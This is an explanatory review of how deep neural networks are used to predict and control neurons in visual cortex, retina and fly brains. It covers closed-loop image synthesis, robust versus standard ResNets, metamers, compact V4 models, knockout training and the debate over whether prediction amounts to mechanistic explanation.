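η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If brightening a pixel slightly would raise the predicted response, the program brightens it, and if that would lower the response, the program darkens it. To reach a particular response t instead of the highest possible one, it moves the pixels in the direction that shrinks (predicted response − t)². The slopes change as the picture changes, so the program takes many small steps.

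Designed images are a harder test than new photographs, partly because searching for the image with the highest predicted response tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose two pictures would each make a site fire 50 spikes per second, and the model predicts 48 for one and 70 for the other. The search picks the second, where the model is more wrong. Responses therefore normally fall somewhat short of the predictions, even for a good model.

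### Driving sites in V4

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to design images for sites in macaque V4. They tried to push a site's firing beyond the levels that natural pictures produce. They also tried to drive one site hard while keeping the others quiet, which is more difficult because neighbouring sites often respond to the same part of a picture. According to MIT News, the synthetic images produced about 40% more activity than natural pictures, and for most sites the researchers could raise the target's firing with little increase in its neighbours'. Bashivan and colleagues describe the method as "not yet perfect".

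Even so, the first result is unlikely to be an accident, because a model that had only learned which photographs most excite a site could not reliably generate an abstract pattern that excites it more than any of those photographs.

However, raising a site's response with a synthesised image is easier than predicting its response to every synthetic image. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, used V4 recordings from three macaques shown rendered objects on natural backgrounds and synthesised patterns without nameable objects. They fitted 38 networks to the responses to the objects. The networks scored from 0.68 to 0.84 on new object pictures but only from 0.35 to 0.61 on the synthetic ones. With a ResNet-50, 85% of sites had a correlation above 0.6 on the object pictures and none fell below 0.4. On the synthetic pictures, 38%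 were above 0.6 and 40% were below 0.4.

When Ren and Bashivan fitted the regression to the synthetic pictures instead, it predicted responses to other synthetic pictures better, so the network did not simply lack features for them. But almost none of that success carried over to the objects. The same units could describe a site's responses to either kind of picture, but only with different weights for each. A neuron has one set of connections for both, so at least one of the two fits must be relying on a correlation that holds only within its own kind of picture.

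Better object recognition didn't close the gap. Ren and Bashivan tested how well the networks recognized objects in sketches, paintings, corrupted photographs and deliberately difficult ones. Accuracy on none of these sets correlated significantly with their neural scores on either kind of picture.

The recording sites in these V4 experiments may mix signals from several cells. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* describes a similar loop for single V4 neurons, so the approach isn't limited to summed activity. The researchers synthesised the image that each fitted model predicted would excite its neuron most, then tested these images in the animals. The preferred images included textures, curves and repeating patterns.

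### Steering several IT sites at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) applied the method to IT and measured its side effects. They recorded from three macaques and typically used the ten or so most reliable sites in each experiment. On the first day, the monkeys saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each. Overnight, the researchers fitted a ResNet-50 to the sites' responses and made small changes to new photographs, usually in 5,000 steps per image. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

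The researchers measured each change in firing in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to about 50 natural photographs. A range of 4σ covers roughly the whole distance from a site's weakest to its strongest normal response. The changes at all n sites form a list, Δ. If û is the direction in which the researchers wanted to move the sites, written as a list of length 1, then

intended effect = Δ · û

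side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖ / √(n − 1)

The first formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The second measures the length of what is left of the change, with a correction for the number of sites. Suppose the goal is to raise only the first of three sites, and the sites change by 4, 0.6 and 0.8. The intended effect is 4. The remainder has a length of 1, so the side effect is 1/√2, or about 0.7.

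In one experiment with seven sites, the altered photographs raised firing at three targeted sites by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, but only the first site went far beyond its normal range. That site fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The second went from a range of 78–223 to an average of 252. The third averaged 152, which is still inside its original range of 27–164.

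When the goal was to raise responses at combinations of sites, the typical intended effect was 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect. Averaging over images raised this ratio to 4.9, because the side effects pointed in different directions for different photographs and partly cancelled. These figures are somewhat favourable because, in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten directions were the ones the model had rated easiest to achieve.

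The model also overestimated the size of the intended effects and underestimated the side effects. Gaziv and colleagues consider three possible causes: each monkey's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network captures, the network may be a wrong model of the ventral stream, or the regression may have been inaccurate. To test the third, they replaced the monkey with a sample of the network's own units, which made the network a perfect model by construction. Even when they fitted the regression on as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Errors in the fitted weights alone can therefore make a closed-loop experiment fall short of its predictions.

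In this experiment, image changes that a person can hardly see shifted the responses of IT sites by several σ, which may be surprising for an area that supports stable recognition. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same percept.

### Two networks with equal scores

Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially robust ResNet-50. To train such a network, a program first finds the small change to each photograph that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photograph. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that minimise

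average over photographs x of [ max error(w, x + δ), for all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The limit ε sets how large a change the network must withstand. Gaziv and colleagues used a network trained with ε = 2. Each of their pictures consists of 150,528 numbers, so a change of that size spread evenly across them would alter each by about half a percent of the range from black to white.

Ren and Bashivan found that most robust versions of ResNet-50 predicted V4 responses to both object and synthetic pictures better than the ordinary version did. The benefit was largest at intermediate values of ε. But across all their networks, robustness didn't correlate with how well a network predicted responses to synthetic pictures, so making a network more robust doesn't necessarily make it a better model.

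*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of network more directly. The researchers recorded from the face patches of IT in two macaques and fitted a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one to each site's responses to 800 natural photographs. On new photographs, the two models scored nearly the same at many sites, as hundreds of networks do on the usual benchmarks. The researchers chose the five most reliable sites for the next step.

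In a test they call parametric control, Prince and colleagues took ten photographs and used each model to turn every one into a sweep of 11 images. The sweep was designed to change the site's response in regular steps, with some images lowering it, some leaving it about the same and some raising it. The technique, called feature accentuation, strengthens or weakens whatever in the photograph the model uses to predict the site's response. It doesn't use a separate image generator, so any strange detail in the result comes from the encoding model. The monkey saw the sweeps the next day.

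| Images made with | First monkey, mean r | Second monkey, mean r |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

Here r measures how closely the recorded responses followed the intended steps. Squaring it gives the share of variance explained, which in the first monkey was about 73% for the robust model and 22% for the standard one. The scores on photographs had not shown this difference. The robust model's sweeps mostly altered coherent face-like contours, while the standard model's altered local texture such as hair and fur.

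Ten sites from face patches are a small sample, though the second monkey is a proper replication. The measure also does not reflect the size of the changes, so a site whose responses changed in the right order at every step, but by only a tenth of the intended amount, could still score close to 1 if the recordings had little noise. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that such shortfalls are common.

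A larger experiment, described in Wang (2025), *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, addresses the worry about the sample with recordings from V3 (an area next to V2), V4 and the front part of IT in five macaques. The team compared ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some of them adversarially trained. Apart from AlexNet, most predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The robust ResNet and the robust transformer consistently produced images that changed the neurons' firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. The advantage of adversarial training therefore isn't confined to one design or to face patches. The October 2026 article from the Kempner Institute reports that the sweeps covered firing rates within and far beyond the neurons' normal range.

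Researchers can also look for fragile models without new recordings by measuring how much a tiny change to an image shifts a model's prediction. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025) did this in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that the approach separates robust models from standard ones. But a sensitive model isn't necessarily wrong, since the IT sites in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment were also sensitive to tiny changes. Researchers still have to check whether the neuron's response to the changed image matches the model's prediction.

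### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace the problem to the regression. To predict a neuron's response, the fitted weights are multiplied by the features of a natural image. To control the neuron, the program changes the image to move its features in the direction of the weights. Natural images vary much more along some features than along others, so errors in the weights can matter very little for prediction and a great deal for control.

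Suppose a layer has two features, a coarse one with a variance of 1 across photographs and a fine-detail one with a variance of only 0.0001. A neuron responds only to the coarse feature, so its true weights are 1 and 0, but the regression estimates them as 1 and 3. An error this large is plausible because, with 800 fitting pictures and noise as variable as the neuron's signal, ordinary regression would typically miss the second weight by about 1/√(800 × 0.0001), or 3.5.

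The mistake barely affects the predictions for photographs. It adds 3² × 0.0001 = 0.0009 to the variance of the predictions, which still correlate at more than 0.999 with the neuron's true response. To raise the response, however, the program changes the features in proportion to their weights, adding three units of fine detail for each unit of the coarse feature. The model predicts that this change will raise the neuron's response by (1 × 1) + (3 × 3) = 10, but it rises by only 1.

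The response in this example still moves in the right direction, so the correlation over a sweep would be perfect without noise, but noise lowers it. If the intended responses have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a model with the right weights gets a correlation of about 0.995. With the wrong weights, the neuron's real changes have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the correlation drops to about 0.71.

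A ridge penalty would shrink the mistaken weight. But a real layer has many weak features, and small errors in their weights can add up in the same way. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large tables of random numbers, to predict which weights are most error-prone given the number of pictures, the number of features and the noise level.

The theory also accounts for another finding from the same project, that some models whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which of another model's images will work. In the example, a better model would change only the coarse feature. The poor model correctly predicts a rise of 1 for that change, because it errs only on images with unusual amounts of fine detail. The models whose own images failed did tend to produce fine-grained changes.

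This weakens one reading of the ResNet comparison, Prince and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training encourages features closer to those of IT. According to the theory, the standard network could instead have the features that matter, along with many weak ones on which the regression makes mistakes. Adversarial training would then help because it penalizes features that tiny pixel changes can alter. If the first explanation is right, the remedy is a new network. If the second is right, it is fitting the regression to more pictures or using a method that keeps the synthetic images close to natural ones. The theory can't settle the matter alone, because it is a simplified linear one and real networks are not linear. Repeating the comparison with different regression methods would help, and Prince and colleagues list this among their next steps.

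### Images on which models disagree

A sweep tests one model at a time. Researchers can also search for a picture that makes two models disagree as much as possible, known as a controversial stimulus. For two models of the same site, the program raises

predicted response of model A − predicted response of model B

and the recorded response shows which of the two was closer. Ren and Bashivan's results suggest that there is plenty of disagreement to exploit. When they picked models whose scores for a site differed by no more than 2%, the models' predictions for individual pictures often differed widely.

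In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared networks as models of human judgement using controversial stimuli, which are images that different networks label differently. One of their tasks was recognising handwritten digits. Kriegeskorte explains the reasoning in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). People and networks both read ordinary digits almost perfectly, so ordinary digits can't show which network is more like a person, but an ambiguous image that one network labels 3 and another labels 7 can. In the 2020 study, networks that had learned how images of each digit are distributed predicted people's answers better than networks that had learned only to tell the digits apart, but none of them matched people fully.

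The same test on IT neurons favoured the robust ResNet. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that images designed so that the standard model predicted high firing and the robust model predicted low firing lowered the neurons' firing, while images designed the other way round raised it. Firing changed as the robust model predicted in both cases, although the two models had done equally well on photographs.

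A controversial stimulus can only rank the models used to generate it. If both models are wrong in the same way, the search does not select for images that reveal the error.

### Metamers

Researchers can also look for metamers, which are different pictures that produce the same activations in a network. The term comes from colour science, where it means physically different lights that look the same. To make a metamer for a network, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the activations in a chosen layer match those for a real photograph. The resulting picture can differ from the photograph in any way that doesn't affect those activations.

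Suppose a layer responds only to the sum of two image features, f₁ + f₂. An image with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0 then produces the same activation as one with f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1. If people can easily tell the two images apart, the layer has lost a distinction that human vision keeps. Regression on photographs could miss this if f₁ and f₂ nearly always rise and fall together in those photographs.

Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott tested this with people in 2023. Metamers from the late layers of leading networks were often completely unrecognisable to people, even though the networks responded to them as they did to the original photographs. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference between networks and people. A network's score on brain benchmarks had little to do with how recognisable its metamers were. These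 results are strong evidence that the networks discard different information from people, but weaker evidence about any one visual area, because a person's judgement draws on the whole brain.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, made metamers of encoding models instead of layers. They fitted 80 networks from 15 design families to eight people's fMRI responses in V1 and human V4 (hV4). For each photograph in a set, they made one metamer per family, a picture for which that family's models predicted nearly the same brain response as for the photograph. They then checked whether other families' models also predicted the same response.

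They measured the mismatch on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average squared difference between the predictions for two unrelated photographs. The mismatch averaged 0.087 for models from the family that made the metamer and 0.413 for other families. It was bound to be somewhat lower for the family that made the metamer, since the program had optimised each picture for that family. But 0.413 is large: taking the square root, pictures that gave nearly the same predictions in one family gave predictions in the others that differed by about 64% as much as those for unrelated photographs.

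The pattern of which families agreed was very similar across people (mean correlation 0.87), so it isn't noise in one brain's recordings. Families differed mainly in how well their metamers carried over in general, and only a little in which particular families they agreed with. Because the comparison is only between models, it can't show which family is closest to V1 or hV4. To find out, researchers would have to show the metamers to people in the scanner and see which leave the brain's response unchanged.

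### What control adds, and what it leaves open

Researchers can separate features that occur together in photographs by deliberately changing the images. If a neuron's response then rises and falls as the model predicts across 11 planned levels, it is much harder to argue that the model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right one. Such control therefore gives better evidence about what a neuron responds to than a score on photographs does.

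Making a neuron fire strongly doesn't show that a model's predictions hold, because researchers can do it without a model of the neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes experiments in which an image generator produced a batch of pictures, the researchers scored each one by the recorded neuron's firing rate, and an optimiser used the scores to propose the next batch. When a closed loop like this includes a model, the evidence for the model comes from its correct predictions, made before the recording, of how strongly the neuron would respond to each picture.

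Even perfect predictions would not settle the mechanism. A recurrent layer that runs through its loop five times can be replaced by a stack of five copies of the layer, with the same weights and the picture's signal fed to each. The stack has no loops, but its final response to every picture, natural or synthetic, is the same. The recurrent layer uses one group of units five times, while the stack has five separate groups, so they are different hypotheses about how cortex is wired. Changing a picture also alters activity at every stage from the retina to IT, whereas electrical stimulation can act on a chosen patch of cortex directly.

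Controlling neural activity with images also doesn't establish that the rest of the brain uses that activity. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish between activity that encodes something about the picture and activity that affects what the system does next. Showing a monkey a series of varied images can reveal that an IT site's firing depends on a certain contour, but to learn whether the monkey relies on that site to recognise a face, one would have to disturb the site and see whether the monkey's choices change.

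None of this matters for some purposes, such as setting neurons to a chosen state, where a model can work even if its internal workings differ from the brain's. DiCarlo told MIT News in 2019 that the V4 results help to establish that these models are useful. Researchers had been debating the separate question of whether the models mimic visual cortex accurately.

Understanding how a model produces its responses requires examining its internal computations. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex (2026)* describes networks small enough for this, including models of individual V4 neurons. The researchers worked out how one of these models detects dots and derived a hypothesis about the circuit behind V4 neurons that prefer dots. Testing the hypothesis requires measuring that circuit, since a very different circuit could respond to the same dots.

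## Do a network's internal parts match the parts of the circuit?

If a network and a piece of cortex work in the same way, we should be able to match parts of the network to cells that do the same job. This is difficult for most networks because they lack several things that every piece of visual cortex has.

### What a standard network leaves out

| | Standard convolutional network | Visual cortex |
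|---|---|---|
| Excitation and inhibition | One unit can excite some units and inhibit others | Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them |
| Route of signals | From each layer to the next | Also back from later areas and sideways within an area |
| Output | A continuous number | Spikes |
| Time | One pass per picture | Responses that change over hundreds of milliseconds |
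| Weights across the visual field | The same filter at every position | Separate connections at every position, and many more neurons for the centre of gaze |

Some of these differences need not affect a network's score. Suppose a unit excites one target with a weight of 2 and inhibits another with a weight of −1. If we replace it with an excitatory unit and an inhibitory unit that both receive its old input, every other unit behaves exactly as before. The new network has more cells and obeys the rule in the table, but researchers could not distinguish it from the old one by regression on its responses. The comparison also leaves out individual spikes, because researchers average a site's spike counts over many showings before they fit anything.

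Shared weights matter more for learning. A network that learns to detect an edge in one corner of a picture can detect it everywhere, while neurons that cover different places have to develop similar tuning separately. Experiments that always show pictures at the centre of gaze hardly test this difference. Recordings can, however, expose a network's lack of feedback, sideways connections and changes over time, because these affect how a site responds to a picture.

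### Late responses and active viewing

*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* reports linear maps from V4 to IT, fitted separately at each moment after a picture appeared. Maps from neighbouring moments resembled each other, but overall the maps fell into an early cluster (56–96 milliseconds) and a late one (106–152 milliseconds) with very different weights. A standard network has a single fixed set of weights between two layers, so it can't reproduce both clusters. But the change in the fitted maps doesn't prove that different connections were in use, because a regression relies on the V4 patterns that vary most, and those may change over time while the connections stay the same.

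What the animal is doing also matters. In most of the benchmark recordings, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* (Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from IT in two macaques, with 155 reliable sites in one and 109 in the other. The monkeys saw the same 1,320 pictures twice, once passively and once while they had to tell objects apart. The researchers scored 38 networks on both sets of responses.

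Although the networks were trained to recognise objects, they predicted the sites worse when the monkey was recognising objects, and the drop was much larger 170–200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than at 70–100 milliseconds. According to the abstract, reverse predictivity was also lower during the task, but the reported test is far from significant (p = 0.577).

The abstract gives test statistics but no effect sizes. A t-value of 15.8 over 38 networks means that the average loss was about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the loss across networks, so nearly every network did worse. The loss could still be small. Fide and colleagues call the discrepancies modest and think that large passive data sets still capture the core of IT's feedforward responses.

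The task must have changed which pictures excited a site most, or made the responses noisier. Simply making each site respond more strongly to every picture wouldn't have changed the networks' scores, because a correlation ignores scale. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because IT responses during the task predicted how accuracy varied from picture to picture better than passive responses did. When the researchers learned a mapping from passive to active IT responses and applied it to the networks' activations, the networks also predicted behaviour better.

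Fide and colleagues interpret the late loss as a sign of recurrent processing. The timing fits, but it would also fit signals about attention or the upcoming choice that reach IT from outside the ventral stream. A network that receives only the picture lacks both kinds of signal.

In *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026), networks trained on still pictures predicted IT responses to natural videos much worse at about 480–570 milliseconds than earlier. Networks trained on video predicted this late period modestly but reliably better than those trained on still pictures. For some neurons, a still-picture network was the best model early in the response and a video network was the best late.

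### Compact models of V4 neurons

A network with tens of millions of parts is hard to compare with a circuit, even if it predicts responses well. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (preprint 2023, *Nature* 2026), Cowley, Stan and colleagues tried to find out how small an accurate model could be. They used recordings from V4 in three macaques and trained on 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures. What they call a neuron is sometimes several cells.

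They first built a large model that passed each picture through the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 and then through an ensemble, a group of convolutional networks whose predictions they averaged. The ensemble had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and explained about 60% of the explainable variance in held-out responses, compared with 45% for the usual linear regression on ResNet-50 features.

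Then they shrank it in two steps:

1. Distillation. The ensemble predicted the responses to 12 million photographs, and the researchers trained a five-layer network with 100 filters per layer on those predictions.
2. Pruning. They removed the filters that contributed least, retrained the network, and repeated this until its accuracy had fallen 5% below the ensemble's.

They did this separately for each neuron. The typical compact model had 164 filters, explained 55% of the variance and was about 5,000 times smaller than the ensemble, which works out to roughly 12,000 parameters. Michigan Public (2026) reports 10,000 parameters and quotes Cowley saying you could send the model in a tweet.

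Cowley and colleagues conclude that the networks neuroscientists normally use are larger than necessary. A small network was enough for their finished model, but they needed a large one to find it. When they trained the small network directly on the recordings, it explained only 11% of the variance.

Nearly all the compact models had many filters in the first three layers and far fewer after that. The early filters were also similar across models. To test how much the neurons could share, the researchers built a model that used the same first three layers for all of them. Ten filters in each of those layers were enough to beat the regression on ResNet-50, and accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. Random filters did worse, so the particular filters matter. On this account, V4 neurons with very different preferences share a small set of simple features and differ in how they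 combine them.

One compact model responded most strongly to a few small dots. None of its filters looked like a dot, so the researchers deleted filters and checked whether the model still distinguished small dots from large ones. In the third layer, they could delete 40 of the 54 filters with little effect. They then studied the six most important filters. Four detected the curved corners of a dot, one corner each, and two responded to long edges and inhibited the output.

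Suppose each corner filter outputs 1 where it finds its corner. For a small dot, the four outputs land on the same spot and add up to 4. The dot has no long edges, so inhibition is weak, say 0.5, and 3.5 gets through the threshold. For a large dot, the four outputs land on four different spots, with a value of 1 each. Its long edges produce an inhibition of 1 at each spot, so nothing gets through. A tiny dot barely excites the corner filters.

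The model improves on a regression on thousands of units because it yields a circuit that one can draw and look for. It predicts that cells that detect corners excite a dot-preferring V4 neuron, and that cells that detect large edges inhibit it. It also predicts that single V1 or V2 neurons feed, directly or indirectly, into V4 neurons with different preferences.

However, the evidence so far concerns responses. The researchers confirmed that V4 contains dot-preferring neurons and that images designed with the compact models raise or lower neurons' activity as predicted, but did not trace any connections. Distillation copies only the ensemble's outputs, and the researchers chose the five-layer design. The compact models also have no loops and no separate inhibitory cells. Cowley and colleagues say that adding such mechanisms would be straightforward, and Pecchia reports in *Small models,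 big insights into vision* that they are now extending the models to video.

### Interneurons in the retina

The retina allows a more direct check, because researchers can record from the cells between its input and its output. Light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues fitted a three-layer convolutional network to the responses of salamander ganglion cells to 50 minutes of jittered photographs. The first two layers each had eight kinds of unit, with a copy of each kind at every position. The network predicted new responses nearly as well as the cells' own variability allowed.

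The researchers then compared the network's hidden units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells that they had recorded in other retinas and never used for fitting. They showed the cells and the network the same flickering checkerboard and, for each cell, found the single unit that correlated best with it, without fitting any weights. These best matches were about as close as the best matches between two recorded cells. The result held when they restarted training from different random weights. The units that best matched real cells were also the most likely to appear in networks fitted to other retinas.

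This is a much stronger result than a good regression score, since the fitting did not require the hidden units to resemble any part of the circuit. It is consistent with the failure of one-to-one matching between animals' brains, because the match here is between kinds of cell, and a retina repeats each kind across its surface much as a convolutional layer repeats a filter. One weakness of the comparison is that the recorded cells were mostly of one type, which responds to darkening, so the similarity between cells may be a poor guide to how closely a perfect model would match them.

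The network also reproduced effects that researchers had discovered with artificial stimuli. For example, when a flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells fire a burst at the moment it was due. To see how the network does this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated how much each hidden unit contributed to the output at each moment. The burst depended on two kinds of unit that respond to darkening and one that responds to brightening, with different timing. A simplified model with only three such pathways also produced the burst. This three-pathway mechanism is a new hypothesis about the retina, which nobody has confirmed by disturbing the cells.

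Ganglion cells fire sooner after a strong flash than after a weak one. An earlier theory attributed this to the different speeds of two pathways, one for brightening and one for darkening. In the network, each pathway produced the effect by itself. This agrees with an older published experiment in which the cells still showed the effect when a drug blocked the brightening pathway.

The correspondence is still imperfect. Some amacrine cells matched the first layer better than the second. All signals in the network pass through the second layer, whereas real bipolar cells also contact ganglion cells directly. Unlike most retinal cells, each unit can both excite and inhibit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect that making each unit do only one would require more than eight kinds of unit per layer, which would bring the network closer to the retina, which has more than 50 types of interneuron.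 The network also has no lateral recurrent connections, and *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes* reports that adding recurrent connections improves predictions of retinal responses to films.

### Silencing cell types in the fly

In fruit flies, researchers can use genetic tools to switch off one type of cell and see what the fly does without it. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a network in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*. They filmed and recorded 459 pairs of flies as the males courted the females. In most of the males, they had silenced one of 23 types of visual projection neuron, which carry signals from the visual system to the central brain.

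The network receives a reconstruction of what the male saw over the last 300 milliseconds and predicts how he moves and sings. All its signals pass through a narrow layer with 23 units, one for each silenced cell type. For instance, when the training data come from a male without working LC10a cells, the program sets the LC10a unit to 0. The researchers call this knockout training.

A small example shows why silencing cell types ties a network's units to them. Suppose a male fly's turning speed is 2a + b, where a and b are the activities of two cell types. One network has a unit for a and a unit for b. In another, the first unit carries 2a + b and the second does nothing. Both predict a normal male's turning speed perfectly. If a and b are both 1 and we silence the first cell type, the fly's turning speed falls from 3 to 1. Setting the first unit to 0 gives 1 in the first network and 0 in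 the second, so only the first network matches the data from silenced flies.

The network reproduced how average behaviour changed from one silenced type to the next, with correlations of at least 0.87 for forward speed and for one kind of song. It had partly been trained to do this, since the training data included males with the same types silenced. The researchers therefore also recorded from five of the cell types in males watching artificial and natural-looking stimuli. The network had never been trained on neural data, but each unit explained about 35% of the explainable variance in its own cell type's responses to the natural-looking stimuli. Networks with the same design but without knockout training did worse.

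When the researchers allowed a weighted sum of all 23 units, the figure rose to about 65%. Much of the information about a cell type was spread over units assigned to other types, so the one-to-one match is only partial. The recorded flies were held still, while those in the training data were courting, which may explain some of the mismatch. The method also can't determine what a cell type responds to if silencing it leaves behaviour unchanged.

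Earlier work suggested that each type of projection neuron detects one feature and triggers one behaviour. In the network, most units responded to several features of the female and contributed to several behaviours. Cowley and colleagues checked this result against a connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain. About 60% of the cell types that feed into the projection neurons contact at least two projection neuron types, and about 56% of the downstream cell types receive input from at least two. This overlap is consistent with a shared code, but many other networks with shared inputs would have it too. The connectome came from a female fly and contains direct connections between projection neurons that the network lacks.

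Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) instead started from the connectome, building a network with the measured connections among 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. A connectome doesn't show how quickly a neuron responds or how strongly a synapse acts, so they estimated those values by training the network to detect motion. The network's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 earlier studies. Its parts correspond to cell types by construction, so the test is whether they respond as those cells do. The fitted values remain uncertain, because several sets of values could perform the task with the same wiring. Knockout data could narrow them down, and Cowley and colleagues suggest applying their training method to networks of this kind.

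### Stimulating IT

No one can yet silence IT neurons type by type, as in the fly, but electrodes can excite a small patch of IT. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used a network to choose where to stimulate in two macaques. The monkeys saw a picture and then chose which of two alternatives it resembled. The researchers tried to push these choices towards one alternative by passing a weak current through one electrode.

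An ordinary layer has no physical layout, so there is nowhere to place an electrode. Mehrer and colleagues used a topographic network, which arranges its units on a flat sheet and receives a penalty in training unless neighbouring units respond alike. They moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes over the sheet until its responses best matched those of the monkey's electrodes, and so paired each real electrode with a place in the network. To simulate a current, they changed the activity of a unit at distance d from the electrode by

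Δr = min(r₀ + γf, 200) × e^(−d/λ)

where r₀ is a baseline of 30 spikes per second, f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into spikes, and λ increases with the current. At a distance of λ, the change is 37% of what it is at the tip. The network then predicted how much each combination of electrode and pictures would shift the monkey's choices.

In the first experiment, the predicted and actual shifts correlated significantly in both monkeys (0.58 and 0.53), but the current did not push their choices in the intended direction on average. The second experiment had more sites to choose from but used only one monkey, because the other's electrodes had deteriorated. This time the current did push choices in the intended direction on average (p = 0.043), but the actual shifts correlated with the predictions at only 0.09.

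The published statistics imply 15 and 19 combinations in the first experiment and about ten in the second. With ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so the second experiment can't show that the predictions failed. It also can't show that using the network to choose sites helped, because the researchers did not stimulate randomly chosen sites for comparison. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the work a proof of principle. It is the right kind of test for a claim about mechanism, but the result only weakly supports the network.

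### Responses, wiring and interventions

These studies match different things, and a made-up example shows how much each kind of match can establish. Suppose that cells A, B and C fire at the same rate as each other for every picture. In one circuit, A drives B and B drives C. In another, A drives B and C separately. Researchers can't distinguish the two circuits by recording these rates, however many pictures they use. A wiring diagram is enough if C receives connections from only one of the other cells. If C receives connections from both, the diagram doesn't show which one drives it. Researchers can then silence B, which stops C from firing in the first circuit but not in the second.

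Interventions are therefore the strongest evidence of the three, but only about the parts that researchers disturb. Silencing A would stop C in both circuits, so it would not show which circuit is present. The measured effect must also be specific. A shift in a monkey's choices after stimulation could come from many different circuits, whereas a change in one cell after another is silenced excludes most of them. The fly study has the best interventions but measures their effects on behaviour, several steps away from the cells. The retina study has the most convincing match between hidden parts but few interventions to support it.

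For the ventral stream, the dot-detecting V4 model is specific enough to test this way. In the made-up dot example, removing the inhibition gives a response of 4 to both the small dot and the large one, so the preference for small dots disappears. If researchers could find the V1 or V2 cells that respond to large edges and inhibit a dot-preferring V4 neuron, silencing them should make that neuron respond more strongly to large dots. If its preference didn't change, the compact model would have the wrong circuit, even though it predicts the neuron's responses to photographs.

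## Does predicting neurons explain how the brain sees?

If silencing the edge-detecting cells changed a dot-preferring V4 neuron's responses as the compact model predicts, few neuroscientists would deny that the model explains something about that neuron. Most networks that predict visual cortex have never been tested this way, and researchers disagree about whether these networks explain anything. Experiments can settle disagreements about what the networks do, but not about what counts as an explanation.

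The same equations can explain one part of a process and only describe another. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published four equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* treats them as a case where prediction and explanation came together, because they give the shape of the pulse and account for it by sodium flowing quickly in and potassium flowing slowly out. But the equations only described how the membrane controlled those currents. Three of the four variables describe how the membrane opens and closes to the two ions, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose the formulas for these variables to fit their measurements. They warned that the good fit was no evidence for the mechanism they had imagined, and biologists found the protein channels responsible only later.

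### The mechanists' requirement

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a rule for telling models that explain a phenomenon from models that only describe or predict it, called the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions produce the phenomenon. Under 3M, a model explains the phenomenon if its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and if the mathematical dependencies between the variables correspond to causes and effects among the parts. Craver had earlier called models that describe or predict without this correspondence "phenomenal models", as *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) recounts.

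An encoding model of an IT site only partly meets the requirement that a model's parts correspond to parts of the brain. The network's layers might correspond to visual areas, and its filters to patterns of synapses. But the 4,096 fitted weights don't correspond to synapses onto the site's cells, because nobody claims that each unit is a neuron that contacts those cells. Anyone who claims that the model explains the site's responses has to specify which of its parts explain them.

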